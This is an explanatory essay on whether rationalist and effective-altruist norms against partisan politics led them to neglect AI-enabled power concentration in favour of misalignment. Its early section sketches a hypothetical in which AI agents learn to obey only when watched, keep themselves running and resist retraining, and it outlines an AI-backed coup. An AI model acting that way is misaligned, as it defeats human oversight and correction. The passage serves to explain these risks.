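# Norms against partisan politics among rationalists and effective altruists, and their effect on which AI risks were prioritized

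## What the norms are, and the rival explanations for what was left out

Rationalists and effective altruists, two overlapping communities, did much to build the field of AI safety, which aims to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophe. Both communities have long discouraged partisan politics, meaning taking sides between parties and candidates. For most of the past two decades, their members also worked far more on the danger of an AI escaping human control than on the danger of a few people using an obedient AI to rule everyone else. Some insiders suspect that an aversion to politics kept this second, political danger off the agenda. Others give different reasons, several of which can be checked against what people wrote at the time.

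### The two communities

The rationalist community gathered around the blog Overcoming Bias and then LessWrong, a website about how human reasoning goes wrong and how to improve it. AI was a concern from the start because the community's most influential writer, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had already worked on it for years. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he tried to say what objective a very powerful AI should have. The Singularity Institute, a small San Francisco organisation, published the paper and later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot* (2021), a critique of his own community, the AI researcher Andrew Critch writes that the institute for a time accounted for a significant share of all public discussion of AI's future.

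Effective altruism dates from the late 2000s. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) describes a movement that wanted a quantifiable answer to how people with means can do the most good, and that offered methods for calculating one. Its members began with global poverty, then took up factory farming and catastrophes that could cut off all future generations. By 2016 the movement's careers organisation, 80,000 Hours, expected AI to be the most transformative technology of our lifetimes. Many of the people it steered towards AI risks before 2020 now lead teams in the field, according to its *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*. Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety work, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its own money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder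 Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

### Misalignment and power concentration

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. Suppose a company trains AI agents to make money within the law and rewards them for results. Wherever breaking the law pays and the company's checks miss it, the training rewards the breach, so the agents learn to obey only when someone might notice. They also learn to keep themselves running, since an agent that is switched off earns nothing. They pass every test, and years later copies of them run most of the economy. When the company tries to retrain them, they have a reason to resist and the power to do so. 80,000 Hours builds its case from steps like these, and expects the result to be humanity's permanent disempowerment and perhaps its extinction.

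Power concentration here means a small group of people using advanced AI to gain vast unchecked power over everyone else. In this case the AI does exactly what its operators want. Suppose a government replaces most of its soldiers and many of its officials with AI systems that take orders from the president's office, and the president then loses an election but stays in office. Such a coup used to need the cooperation of thousands of people, any of whom could refuse or stall. This one needs only the few people who control the AI systems. *Extreme power concentration* (2026), a post on LessWrong, points out that societies inherited this check on power without anyone designing it, and that they could lose it. Earlier writers in the field mostly discussed the danger as "stable totalitarianism", a totalitarian regime that lasts for many centuries or indefinitely.

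The post quotes Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Oxford group Forethought, comparing the two stories. In both, humanity develops superhuman AI and the AI seizes power. They differ over whether the AI is misaligned and seizes power for itself, or is controlled by a small group and seizes power for them.

The numbers of people working on each are much further apart. 80,000 Hours estimates that around 1,000 people research alignment and control and some tens work directly on AI-enabled power concentration, while *Extreme power concentration* estimates that perhaps a dozen work on power concentration full-time. These are guesses by people who want the field to grow, but power concentration would still be the smaller field even if its count were ten times too low.

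### Three norms that people run together

People inside and outside these communities often speak of a single norm against politics. There are at least three, and they bind different people.

The norm for discussion is that members should not argue party politics on the community's websites. Raemon (2021) summarised LessWrong's version in *LessWrong Political Prerequisites*. Members should read thirteen posts before discussing politics on the site, ten of them by Yudkowsky, starting with his essay "Politics is the Mind-Killer". They should be extra careful and charitable when they do discuss it. Political posts are allowed, but moderators keep those that respond to the news off the front page so that mostly longtime readers see them.

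The organisational rule is that the movement should not take sides as a movement. Low (2024) set out this rule in *Advice for EA org staff and EA group organisers*, on behalf of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports local groups. The rule is partly legal, since American public charities may not intervene in election campaigns, and Low extends the restriction to organisations that depend on grants from such charities. When two members shared *U.S. Democracy Preservation & Politics*, a discussion course for local groups, a commenter reminded them that most American groups fall under the ban because of their funding.

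The rest of Low's advice concerns practical risks. If an issue becomes associated with one party, the other party may undo the work when it wins. Members may find it harder to cooperate with people elsewhere on the political spectrum, and their own standards of reasoning may slip. Low does not tell anyone to give up political work, and thinks its benefits could be extremely high. The rule also does not apply to private citizens. *When does it make sense to support/oppose political candidates on EA grounds?* describes a long culture of shying away from partisan politics, but names Moskovitz, Tuna and the podcast host Rob Wiblin as prominent members who publicly opposed Donald Trump.

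*The Case for Being Nonpartisan*, from the Center for Reducing Suffering, uses "nonpartisan" to mean declining to identify with a political tribe. A nonpartisan person in this sense can still hold strong stances far from the political centre.

Donors' reputational caution, meaning their reluctance to fund work that could embarrass them, their grantees or the movement, is harder to document because nobody has to write it down. In the podcast episode *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, argues that starting in mid-2023 or early 2024, a project's reputational risk had to be obviously low, not just low, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to ask for exceptions. The hosts warn that the episode is one-sided.

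Each norm would leave different evidence. A norm against discussing partisan politics would reduce how much people wrote about political topics, while donors' caution should leave proposals that nobody funded. The norm that keeps movement organisations out of campaigns cannot by itself explain why so few people studied AI-enabled coups, since a paper on coups endorses no candidate. The Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, restricts only posts about particular candidates and posts about policy issues far from the movement's causes, so an essay on AI and dictatorship could have appeared on its front page.

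### How effective altruists compare problems

Effective altruists have a standard tool for deciding what to work on. They ask how important a problem is, how tractable, and how neglected. Holden Karnofsky developed the framework around 2013 at what became Open Philanthropy, and Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out a quantitative form in late 2014. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives it as a product of three ratios:

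(good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra person)

Importance is the first ratio, tractability the second and neglectedness the third. When you multiply them, the intermediate terms cancel, which leaves the good that one extra person does.

Suppose that completely solving a problem would give the world a million years of healthy life, and that doubling the effort on it would solve a tenth of the problem. Only the number of people already working on it varies.

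| | 100 people at work | 1,000 people at work |
|---|---|---|
| Importance: healthy years per 1% solved | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Tractability: % solved per 1% more people | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Neglectedness: % more people per extra person | 1 | 0.1 |
| Healthy years per extra person | 1,000 | 100 |

A newcomer to a problem with a tenth as many people working on it does ten times as much good. The reasoning is that returns diminish, since the people who arrive early take the best opportunities. 80,000 Hours adds that neglectedness is a good sign only if others neglect the problem for bad reasons, rather than because nothing can be done about it.

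### Four explanations

Why, then, did power concentration get so little of the field's effort? There are four main candidates.

The taboo explanation is that the norms kept the subject out. Critch suspects something similar, that people who doubted their own ability to stay sane about politics may have stopped thinking about power altogether. If he is right, there should be little writing on the subject, even to dismiss it, and the avoidance should extend to politically charged topics unrelated to AI. AI researchers outside the two communities should have taken up the subject more readily, and interest inside them should rise when the norms loosen.

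The estimate explanation is that people assessed the problem and found it crowded or unpromising. If so, there should be assessments with headcounts, funding figures or arguments about tractability, written before the problem was ranked low, not after someone challenged the ranking. The ranking should also change when the figures do. Some written assessments exist, under the older label of stable totalitarianism.

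The "crowded" explanation looks doubtful. If only some tens of people work on AI-enabled power concentration now, the area was probably not crowded in 2015, unless the estimators counted everyone who defends democracy. The "unpromising" explanation is easier to believe. Even in 2026, *Extreme power concentration* reports that most people agree the danger is large and many are not sure what to do about it.

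The priority explanation is that people thought misalignment was more likely, or that it came first. A would-be dictator can use AI to seize power only if the AI obeys, and an AI that obeys nobody defeats the dictator along with everyone else. This is a natural way to order the two dangers, and both 80,000 Hours and *Extreme power concentration* introduce power concentration by asking readers to suppose that alignment has succeeded. If this explanation is right, we should find that people gave this reason, ideally with probabilities. We should also find that members who felt at ease with politics ranked the dangers the same way as members who did not, and that attention turned to power concentration as AI systems grew more obedient.

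But a danger that arrives second may still need early work, because rules about who may command a powerful AI also take years to write and enforce.

The last explanation is that people thought about who would control AI but deliberately avoided discussing it, for fear that companies and governments would start to fight over it. Critch reports that influential rationalists did this and that he sometimes did it himself. He quotes Yudkowsky, who called the early sense of common purpose "a fragile equilibrium" that he had to defend whenever someone asked whom a friendly AI would be friendly to.

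Silence of this kind should cover control of AI but leave people free to talk about immigration or prisons, whereas a general taboo on politics would cover all three. People should also have been franker in private than in public, and the silence should have ended once a contest over AI had plainly begun, since by then there was nothing left to protect. These predictions are hard to test because people who keep quiet leave few documents, and people who never thought of a problem can later misremember their silence as discretion.

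These explanations can all be partly true, even of the same person. Someone who finds politics unpleasant may be quick to accept an argument that misalignment should take priority.

### What a taboo does to an estimate

The taboo and estimate explanations are harder to combine than they seem. A taboo makes a topic more neglected by driving people away. In the table above, a taboo that drove off 900 of 1,000 workers would make the next worker ten times as valuable. A taboo also meets 80,000 Hours' requirement that a topic be neglected for a bad reason, because it reflects people's discomfort with the topic and not whether anything can be done about it. An honest neglectedness estimate should therefore move a tabooed topic up the list. If the topic stays at the bottom, either the estimators judged it unimportant or intractable, or they did not apply the formula to it.

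Two complications weaken the point without removing it. First, a taboo can make a problem less tractable as well as reduce the number of people working on it, since work that draws hostility or cannot find a funder achieves less. Second, the formula counts everyone's effort, while these norms bind only two small communities. Party politics attracts vast sums whether or not a few thousand rationalists take part, so its lack of neglect is a fair reason to leave elections alone. The communities' abstention matters far more for a question that few outsiders work on, and for years the question of who would control advanced AI was nearly that neglected.

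People who fairly judged elections to be a crowded cause could therefore assume the same about AI and concentration of power without estimating it. This is easy to do because the estimate depends on who is counted. Judges, journalists and political scientists all work against tyranny, most of them with no thought of AI. Including them makes power concentration look crowded, while excluding them leaves almost no one working on it. 80,000 Hours counts only the people who aim at the problem directly, and accounts for indirect effort by adjusting its tractability score. It also warns that a motivated person could make a problem look more or less pressing by redefining it.

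That warning suggests how to tell an honest "it is not neglected" from a cover for avoiding political work. An honest estimator counts the people working on both dangers by the same standard. Anyone who counts every defender of democracy as working against power concentration should also count every engineer who tries to make software behave as working against misalignment. An honest estimator also has a figure for how much work is being done, or can find one when asked, and changes the ranking if the figure turns out to be small.

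## 2004–2010: "Politics is the Mind-Killer" and the question "friendly to whom?"

LessWrong's norm about politics goes back to *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, a short post Yudkowsky published on Overcoming Bias on 18 February 2007, two years before LessWrong opened. The post is mostly advice about choosing examples, though readers later cited it for much more than that. In 2004, Yudkowsky had also given a reason for not wanting people to argue about who would control a powerful AI, which had little to do with Democrats and Republicans.

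### The advice of 2007

Yudkowsky begins by arguing that politics decided which of our distant ancestors lived, had children and had allies. The side you took in an argument could get you killed or let you kill a rival. He thinks that people arguing about the minimum wage today are using instincts that evolved for those stakes. He calls the evolutionary reasons obvious and cites no research for them, and at least one reader later asked whether there was any.

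Yudkowsky advises anyone making a point about science or rationality to avoid examples from current politics. If the point is itself political, he suggests a historical example, such as the fate of Louis XVI. He calls politics "an important domain to which we should individually apply our rationality", but a terrible one in which to learn or discuss rationality unless everyone in the discussion is already rational.

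He argues that in politics, people treat arguments as soldiers. Once they know which side they are on, they feel bound to support every argument for it and attack every argument against it, because criticising a bad argument for their own side feels like stabbing a comrade in the back. He thinks this happens even to scientists who weigh evidence fairly in their work.

Yudkowsky's example comes from AI. Textbooks on nonmonotonic reasoning, in which new facts can overturn earlier conclusions, used a standard puzzle: Quakers are pacifists, Republicans are not, and Richard Nixon was both, so was Nixon a pacifist? Many other pairs of conflicting generalisations would have worked as well. He suspects that whoever wrote the puzzle could not resist a dig at the other side. The example distracted students from the logic and may have made Republicans among them feel unwelcome in the field.

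He ends by saying that he does not want the blog to be apolitical or to copy Wikipedia's neutral point of view. Writers whose topic involves attempts to ban evolution from schools should feel free to discuss them, he says, but should not blame the whole Republican Party, since some readers may be Republicans who think a few rogues are responsible.

"Politics is the Mind-Killer" would not have stopped anyone from writing about who would command a powerful AI. The American parties did not disagree about the subject in 2007, so a writer had no side to defend and no easy dig at the other side to resist. If the post did discourage people from discussing the subject, it was because of how they interpreted it.

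### From a caution to a rule

In *Avoid Unnecessarily Political Examples* (2021), Raemon counted four claims in "Politics is the Mind-Killer" but observed that people remembered the title and repeated that to their friends. Some took it to mean that politics is bad, and LessWrong "ended up having a vague norm about avoiding politics at all". Raemon was unsure whether this had done harm, and reposted the whole essay under a title that named only its advice on examples. A commenter suggested that the norm also arose because it was politer to tell newcomers that politics is the mind-killer than to tell them that they personally weren't reasoning well enough to join in.

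LessWrong's reference page *Politics Is The Mind-Killer*, which introduces a series of Yudkowsky's essays, has the same slant. It quotes the evolutionary story and the passage about soldiers but leaves out the advice on examples and the sentence about not being apolitical.

By 2014 the slogan was annoying people, including Miri Mogilevsky, whose complaint Rob Bensinger relays in *Politics is hard mode* (2014). She thought it odd to single out politics when people form tribes over everything. Psychologists, for example, had just split into camps over whether some well-known studies could be replicated, and were accusing each other of bullying and witch-hunts. She also thought the word "politics" covered too much. Many people would apply it to her describing what it was like to be a woman at mostly male meetings, even though the men who ran those meetings wanted to know why so few women came.

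Mogilevsky's best point is that nobody meets the exception for people who are already rational, so anyone who takes it literally must think about politics alone, without help from the people best able to give it. She did not blame Yudkowsky for how people used his title. She first saw the phrase in comment threads, where people used it to sneer at anyone who cared about politics, and her opinion of the idea improved once she read the post.

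Yudkowsky replied to her briefly that "national politics as seen on TV" would often have been closer to what he meant, and that he had no quarrel with discussing a community's own affairs. He was suspicious of the claim that national politics should be the top priority, because one person can hardly influence so large a group. He credited part of this to the economist Robin Hanson. This argument about tractability does not appear in the 2007 post, which is about how badly people reason.

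Bensinger wanted to replace the slogan with "politics is hard mode", after the more difficult setting in a video game. He argued that difficulty comes in degrees and differs from person to person, and that the new phrase would encourage people to get better at discussing politics rather than avoid it, without insulting anyone. He said, however, that he was not trying to get more people to talk about politics.

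Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, objected in the comments. He pointed out that driving with your eyes closed is also hard mode, and that a driver who hits a tree at least finds out, while people who reason badly about politics can go their whole lives thinking that everyone else is wrong. He also reported that in 2014 the median post on politics on his blog drew roughly 3,000 page views. Posts on race and gender drew 8,000, and posts he tagged as things he would regret writing drew 16,000, about five times as many as posts on rationality. He thought LessWrong was at serious risk of falling in love with politics, and wrote that "as soon as we relax the taboo on it we are doomed".

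By 2014 Alexander, a prominent member, was defending what he called a taboo on politics. His page views show that political posts attract many readers, which gives a site that wants to discuss obscure questions good reason to limit them. But the question of who would control advanced AI was itself obscure in 2014, so his argument gives no reason to limit discussion of it and some reason to protect it.

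In 2019, one member wrote on the site that the slogan had put them off politics. They had taken the exception for rational people to mean that politics was never worth discussing, and so came late to policy work in an area where real influence was possible. They blamed their own careless reading more than Yudkowsky's writing. The taboo explanation needs testimony of this kind, but this is a single case, recalled years later, and it concerns policy in general, not AI.

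### Neglectedness enters the rules

The moderators who relaunched LessWrong in 2017 wrote the norm into their front-page guidelines. They listed "hot-button political issues" among the topics to keep to a minimum, along with topics that everyone was already discussing and topics that would matter for only a couple of weeks. They quoted the 2007 post in support, but ended the quotation before its exception for people who are already rational. They also gave their own reason, that such issues "often (though not always) score poorly on tractability and neglectedness".

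The moderators used effective altruism's vocabulary to justify keeping politics off a page. Their reasoning was probably sincere, at least for the topics they had in mind. They gave no figures, but newspapers and television obviously already cover what a politician did this week. They also had a separate rule about crowded topics with a sensible test, which was whether a writer would find it hard to say something new. In 2017, an essay on how a president might use AI to stay in power after losing an election would easily have passed that test.

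The moderators admitted that the boundary of what counted as political was unclear, asked users to judge for themselves, and discouraged arguing about it. A nervous writer could avoid the question by choosing another topic. The rule applied only to the front page, and members could post whatever they liked on their personal blogs on the site, but those posts reached fewer readers. In the discussion under *Avoid Unnecessarily Political Examples*, Raemon acknowledged that even many longtime members did not know there were personal posts they might want to see. One member learned only then that a button would display them.

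### Disputes over what counts as politics

Bensinger had pointed out that any ban on politics falls harder on people who object to the status quo, because people tend to think of the status quo as apolitical and of objections to it as political.

The coronavirus pandemic was then a hard case for the moderators. They had largely stopped putting news about the virus on the front page in May 2020, after many readers complained that it was crowding out everything else. In December they began regularly making an exception for the weekly updates of Zvi Mowshowitz, who mixed his analysis of the data with calls to abolish the World Health Organization and insults to New York's mayor. One reader reasonably asked why this did not count as politics.

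The moderators replied that the posts did break the guidelines, but that they were allowing them because many members lacked good information and their health was at risk. Another member thought Mowshowitz was objecting to business as usual in an emergency, which cut across left and right. The reader who had complained was not satisfied. This reader argued that exempting a few trusted members made it a different kind of rule, and that the site appeared to be endorsing its own tribe's opinions about American government. The reader also mentioned in passing that AI safety is political.

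This episode suggests that the rules alone did not keep AI and power off the agenda. When moderators thought a subject urgent and trusted the writer, they allowed posts far more abrasive than an essay on AI and dictatorship needed to be. The rules had also narrowed by August 2021, when Raemon summarised them. They then limited the visibility of news-driven posts, a category that would hardly include an essay on who should command a superhuman AI.

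Some members noticed early on that the site's norm against discussing politics was hard to reconcile with its favourite subject, AI. One wrote that it was strange to discuss ethics and AI systems that would take over the world and expect never to reach a political controversy. Any scheme for an AI that acts on everybody's values has to weigh one person's values against another's, which makes it a voting system. Another member answered that people could still discuss AI sanely because the political parties did not care about it yet. On this view, the norm did not cover AI or the question of who would control it.

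### Do people reason worse about politics?

The norm rests on a claim about psychology, and psychologists have tested it. The best-known experiment is by Dan Kahan, Ellen Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*. They measured how good 1,111 American adults were with numbers, then showed each of them a small table and asked what it meant. For some people the table gave the results of a trial of a skin cream:

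| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Patients who did not | 107 | 21 |

The cream looks harmful, because about three patients improved for each one who got worse with it, compared with about five without it. A quick reader might conclude that the cream works because 223 is the biggest number. Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, which reverses the right answer. For the rest, the table compared cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns in public with cities that had not, and showed how many in each group had seen crime fall or rise.

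On the skin cream question, people who were better with numbers got the right answer more often, whatever their politics. On the gun question, they were much more likely to work out the ratios when the result suited their side, and they tended to stop at the quick answer when that suited them. Among people who were poor with numbers, those whose politics fitted the right answer were 25 percentage points more likely to find it than those whose politics did not. Among people who were good with numbers, the gap was 45 points.

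If that is right, Yudkowsky's exception for people who are already rational applies to nobody, because skill makes the bias worse. But this part of the result has not held up well. Persson and colleagues (2021) fixed their analysis in advance and found much weaker support for it in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no support for it in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample*.

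It is also unclear how much of the bias is loyalty to a side, an objection that Tappin, Pennycook and Rand raised against this whole family of experiments in 2020. Someone who already believes, perhaps for decent reasons, that banning handguns reduces crime will check a table more closely if it appears to show the opposite, as a careful scientist would with a surprising result. Researchers can randomly assign the tables but not people's prior beliefs, so it is hard to separate the effect of loyalty from the effect of those beliefs.

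The experiment is close to a direct test of the 2007 advice about examples, and its results support that advice. People did the same sums differently when the subject was guns instead of skin cream, so skin cream is the better example for teaching ratios.

The experiment supports the broader norm much less strongly. Participants answered alone, so it cannot show whether discussion with thoughtful people reduces or worsens the bias, which was the point Mogilevsky had raised. It also used an issue on which Americans had long since taken sides, so it does not show whether people reason badly about a question that neither party has taken up. For most of the period, the control of advanced AI was such a question.

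### An AI that nobody would fight over

Yudkowsky's other reason for steering people away from the question of control dates from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He thinks the programmers of a superhuman AI should start it with a procedure, which he calls the initial dynamic, for working out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. The AI should act where those wishes agree, rather than on a list of the programmers' own values.

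Yudkowsky explains the idea with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would not give him what he wants. An AI that helps people must work out the wish behind a request, and he proposes that it do this for all of humanity at once.

One of his several aims for this design is to avoid giving people alive today a motive to fight over the initial dynamic. An AI that will serve whoever programs it gives everyone a reason to build it first, or to take it from whoever does. If the AI would consult all of humanity no matter who had programmed it, the programmer would gain no special advantage, and people would have much less to fight over.

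Yudkowsky imagines a man named Dennis who thinks he ought to own the world. Yudkowsky will listen to anyone's advice about what the AI should do, but he strikes out the adviser's own name before reading the advice. People who cannot recommend themselves have little reason to recommend Dennis. That leaves them to recommend a general policy, and Yudkowsky thinks most people would choose to count everyone.

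Yudkowsky tests this on a hard case, an imagined team of al-Qaeda programmers who are brilliant, devout and afraid of making a mistake. One of them asks what advice they would give to an atheistic American Jew who was building a superintelligence. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, since he would refuse. They need advice that he would accept and that would still rescue him from what they see as his errors. The best they can find is to tell him to distrust his present opinions, ask what he would think if he knew more, and include the whole world. Yudkowsky says he would give the terrorists the same advice, so two sides that disagree about nearly everything could agree on how to start the AI.

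The argument has a gap where concerns about power concentration would later appear. Yudkowsky asks readers to set aside every project run by a Dennis who simply wants to take over the world, or by people too reckless to doubt themselves. He then asks whether the remaining projects would have anything to fight over, and answers that he does not know.

Yudkowsky paid little attention to the Dennises because he expected anyone foolish about an AI's values to be foolish about the engineering too, and to lose control of the AI. If al-Qaeda built one, he expected a solar system covered in tiny copies of the Qur'an, which would be no better for al-Qaeda than for anyone else. He thought well-meaning university researchers with millions in venture capital would cause the same kind of disaster, and were far more likely to build an AI first. This is the priority explanation, which he gave in 2004 without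 any probabilities.

It depends on moral caution and technical skill going together, but they don't have to. Careful people could solve the technical problem, and Dennis could then buy their work, copy it or take it by force.

Yudkowsky also disliked the question for a reason that sounds much more like a taboo. He thought that asking about al-Qaeda gave people an excuse to "go back to screaming about politics", which feels like progress because human minds evolved for tribes of a couple of hundred. He made this evolutionary argument in the 2004 paper, three years before "Politics is the Mind-Killer", and applied it to the question of who might build a dangerous AI. If his distaste for politics did push that question aside, the paper is better evidence for it than the 2007 post.

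He distrusted arguments about an AI's goals in general, calling them easy, fun and distracting. He reasoned that the designer's wishes make no difference until someone solves the technical problem, and that debating them before then is like planning the victory party before the revolution.

### "Friendly to who?"

Yudkowsky wrote plainly in his public 2004 paper that a friendly AI should be friendly to everyone. In conversation, however, he avoided the question, defending the early common purpose when somebody demanded to know "Friendly to who?" In the recollection that *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot* quotes, he blamed the 2015 launch of OpenAI, whose backers included Elon Musk, for turning a shared danger into a dispute about who should own the technology.

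He presumably reasoned that as long as everyone believes an uncontrolled AI would kill them all, nobody gains by building one first, and everyone can go slowly. Asking whose AI it will be implies that somebody could win, so each group fears that another will, hurries, and spends less time on safety. The question has this effect even when the people asking it are calm and well informed.

"Politics is the Mind-Killer" (2007) is about people who reason badly once they have a side, and it recommends better reasoning or a better example. The silence about who would control an AI was instead aimed at companies and governments that might overhear. Even perfectly rational people, who would not need the post's advice, might keep quiet about this, just as two governments trying to avoid an arms race might keep quiet about how much a new weapon would help whoever had it first.

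The evidence suggests that people did ask whom a friendly AI would be friendly to, though at least one influential person discouraged the question. In the same years, another contributor to Overcoming Bias openly distinguished whether an AI would be friendly from whether the project that built it would treat the losers of the race decently. This writer suggested that rival projects could buy shares in one another, so that nobody lost everything. Yudkowsky also recalled having to keep defending the common purpose, which suggests that people kept asking.

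The Singularity Institute had also given a more practical reason for staying out of politics. In an earlier design document, it predicted that any rules Congress adopted for AI would be completely unworkable. It also expected the most advanced projects to attract the brightest researchers, whom it considered the most likely to make an AI friendly. A critic told the institute that ignoring the political process was a fundamental error. They disagreed about whether politics would work, and neither position depended on finding politics distasteful.

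Yudkowsky gave his account of the silence from memory, after the common purpose had collapsed, and it is better evidence of his own motives than of how many people followed him. He does date the start of the fight to 2015, so anyone who kept avoiding the question of who would control AI after that needed a different reason.

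## 2011–2020: effective altruism settles on nonpartisanship

Effective altruists adopted the rationalists' caution about politics but justified it differently. Yudkowsky's "Politics is the Mind-Killer" warned that people reason badly once they have a side. Effective altruists worried more that a newcomer to a fight between two huge camps changes almost nothing, and that the money would do more good if spent on mosquito nets. Robin Hanson, the economist who ran Overcoming Bias, had made a version of this argument there in May 2007, three months after Yudkowsky's post.

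### Pulling the rope sideways

In *Policy Tug-O-War*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson asks readers to imagine a space with a dimension for each of the thousands or millions of policy features a government could change. Public debate covers only a few, such as the overall tax rate or the abortion rate. The political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal found that a single dimension explains 85% of the variation in votes in the US Congress. Hanson thinks we can learn from this how people form coalitions, but little about which policies matter. Many dimensions that nobody argues about greatly affect human welfare.

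Hanson compares each popular dimension of policy to a rope with a crowd at either end. People who want to belong pick a rope and pull. He argues that people who want better policy should pull sideways, since few will bother to resist and few have looked for improvements there. On taxes, he would leave alone the overall rate and the share the rich pay, and ask instead whether to tax leisure, height or beauty, or whether this year's tax should depend on last year's income. He also thinks people should doubt that they know better than everyone else which way to pull on the main dimensions.

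Hanson admits that support for sideways proposals is harder to find. Readers will try to work out whether such a proposal is for or against higher taxes, and if they can't, they will suspect the person who made it of disloyalty.

The phrase became a slogan anyway. *Pulling the Rope Sideways* describes how a few rationalists bought a rope to test the idea. Pulling sideways moved the rope about as far as pulling in the usual direction, and they joked that they should pick a side. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one member used Hanson's image to propose that the movement make staying apolitical an official virtue, arguing that nobody would try to block malaria nets. Another replied that members should treat political questions like any others, by looking at the evidence and taking sides, but with extra care.

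### What an extra million buys

Economists have a simple formula for this kind of fight, the Tullock contest. Milchtaich and Zahojay (2023) set it out in *Altruism and Spite in Tullock Contest*, with lobbying as their example. If your side spends x and the other side spends y, your chance of winning is

x ÷ (x + y)

Suppose you have one more million to give to your side:

| Your side spends | Other side spends | Chance of winning | Chance with one more million | Gain in percentage points |
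|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 100 million | 50% | 50.25% | 0.25 |
| 1 million | 1 million | 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 1 million | 100 million | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 100 million | 1 million | 99.01% | 99.02% | 0.01 |

The same million achieves about 67 times as much in the small, even contest as in the big one. In general, a small extra sum adds y ÷ (x + y)² per unit spent. When both sides spend the same amount s, this is 1 ÷ 4s, so doubling what everyone spends halves what the next donor achieves. Effective altruists already called this rule neglectedness. Here it follows from rivalry alone, whereas they usually explained it by saying that early donors take the best opportunities.

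The third row weakens the case for dismissing politics as crowded. A donor to a side that is outspent a hundred to one gets four times as much for the money as a donor to either of the big, evenly funded camps. Total spending on an issue is therefore a poor guide to the value of a donation unless you also know how it divides between the sides.

The formula also leaves out what is at stake, so the amount other people spend on elections can't settle whether they are a good cause. If you thought the right result in an election was worth $50 billion to the world, raising its chances by a quarter of a percentage point would be worth about $125 million, far more than the $1 million spent. Hanson's point about modesty greatly reduces that figure. If you are only 55% sure that your side is the better one, and would do equal harm the other 45% of the time, the value falls by nine-tenths, to $12.5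 million, which is still more than you spent.

American political spending is also smaller than people assume. Slate Star Codex's *Too Much Dark Money In Almonds* (2019) concludes that Elon Musk's fortune at the time could have paid for all of American politics, on both sides, for a two-year election cycle. News sites were cheap too. Mashable sold for less than $50 million, and buyers of news sites seemed to be paying for the advertising and subscription income, with almost nothing extra for political influence.

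The formula fails when a problem has no organised opponents. If y is zero, the first dollar wins outright, which is clearly wrong for malaria, because nets cost money even when nobody lobbies against them. The ordinary account of diminishing returns works better for such problems.

Neglectedness can also be a poor guide when success needs a majority. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that effective altruists were too quick to assume diminishing returns. A commenter noted that if you knew exactly how people would vote, winning over another voter would be worth nothing unless that voter made the majority. *Neglectedness is overrated* makes a similar point about protest movements, in which each new member makes the cause more visible and harder to ignore. In such cases, an additional supporter may do more good by joining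 a campaign that already has many.

The question of who would control advanced AI was neglected and about as far from the usual political disputes as a policy question can get, so Hanson's advice would have directed people towards it. It might not have stayed outside those disputes, since companies and governments could far outspend effective altruists. But people who kept quiet for fear of starting a contest over the question could not honestly have said that many others were already working on it.

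### The charge that effective altruists ignore power

Meanwhile, outsiders accused effective altruists of using their method to avoid politics. In a 2015 review of *Doing Good Better*, by William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, the philosopher Amia Srinivasan asked what the expected marginal value of becoming an anti-capitalist revolutionary would be. Answering would require putting a value and a probability on an unrecognisably different world, which she did not think anyone could do. She argued that the movement therefore left out trade, debt, nationalism and imperialism, and did not "try to understand how power works".

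She did not claim that this was inevitable. *Thread for discussing critical review of Doing Good Better*, where effective altruists discussed the review, quotes her conceding that people committed to doing the most good might end up supporting a revolution. She also noted that some members had taken up political advocacy, for example on factory farming.

In 2017, the political philosopher Iason Gabriel made the related charge that the movement's preference for measurable results biased it against political change, whose results are hard to measure. Not all such critics are on the left. In the discussion of *My new article on EA and the systemic change objection*, a commenter distinguished the socialist version of the objection from the development economist Lant Pritchett's, which the commenter thought closer to neoliberalism.

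80,000 Hours replied in 2015 that effective altruists love systemic change and that many were already working on it. By then, the movement's largest donors were funding political causes. The philosopher Brian Berkey gave a more careful answer, which Freiman (2025) quotes in *Is Effective Altruism Anti-political?*, a defence of the movement. Berkey thinks that effective altruists should take collective action seriously, but that a person often cannot be sure enough others will join. In his view, becoming a revolutionary is a poor use of a life if there are far too few others for the revolution to succeed, even if the revolution would be a good thing.

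Freiman illustrates this with a lake in which hundreds of children are drowning. The town is building a fence around it to end the drownings. You can help with the fence, which will succeed or fail with or without you, or you can be a lifeguard and save several children. Freiman says you should be a lifeguard. If you could make a real difference to the fence, effective altruism would already tell you to build it, so the critics are either recommending wasted effort or agreeing with the movement.

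This is a good answer to people who recommend revolution. It is weaker when a small group could succeed together but each member, reasoning alone, does something else. Another philosopher, Alexander Dietz, imagines two donors who could each give to a group that lobbies for freer immigration. If both give, the group will succeed and millions of people will escape poverty, but if only one gives, it will fail. Each donor could instead give to a charity that hands cash to the poor, which would certainly lift one person out of poverty. Neither donor trusts the other, so both give to the charity and two people escape poverty.

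Freiman's solution is a contract in which each donor pledges, say, $5,000, which goes to the lobbyists only if total pledges reach $10 million. If pledges fall short, donors get their money back with a $200 bonus, so nobody loses by pledging first. This would work, but somebody has to organise it, and Freiman accepts that leaders who could and don't have failed by the movement's own standard.

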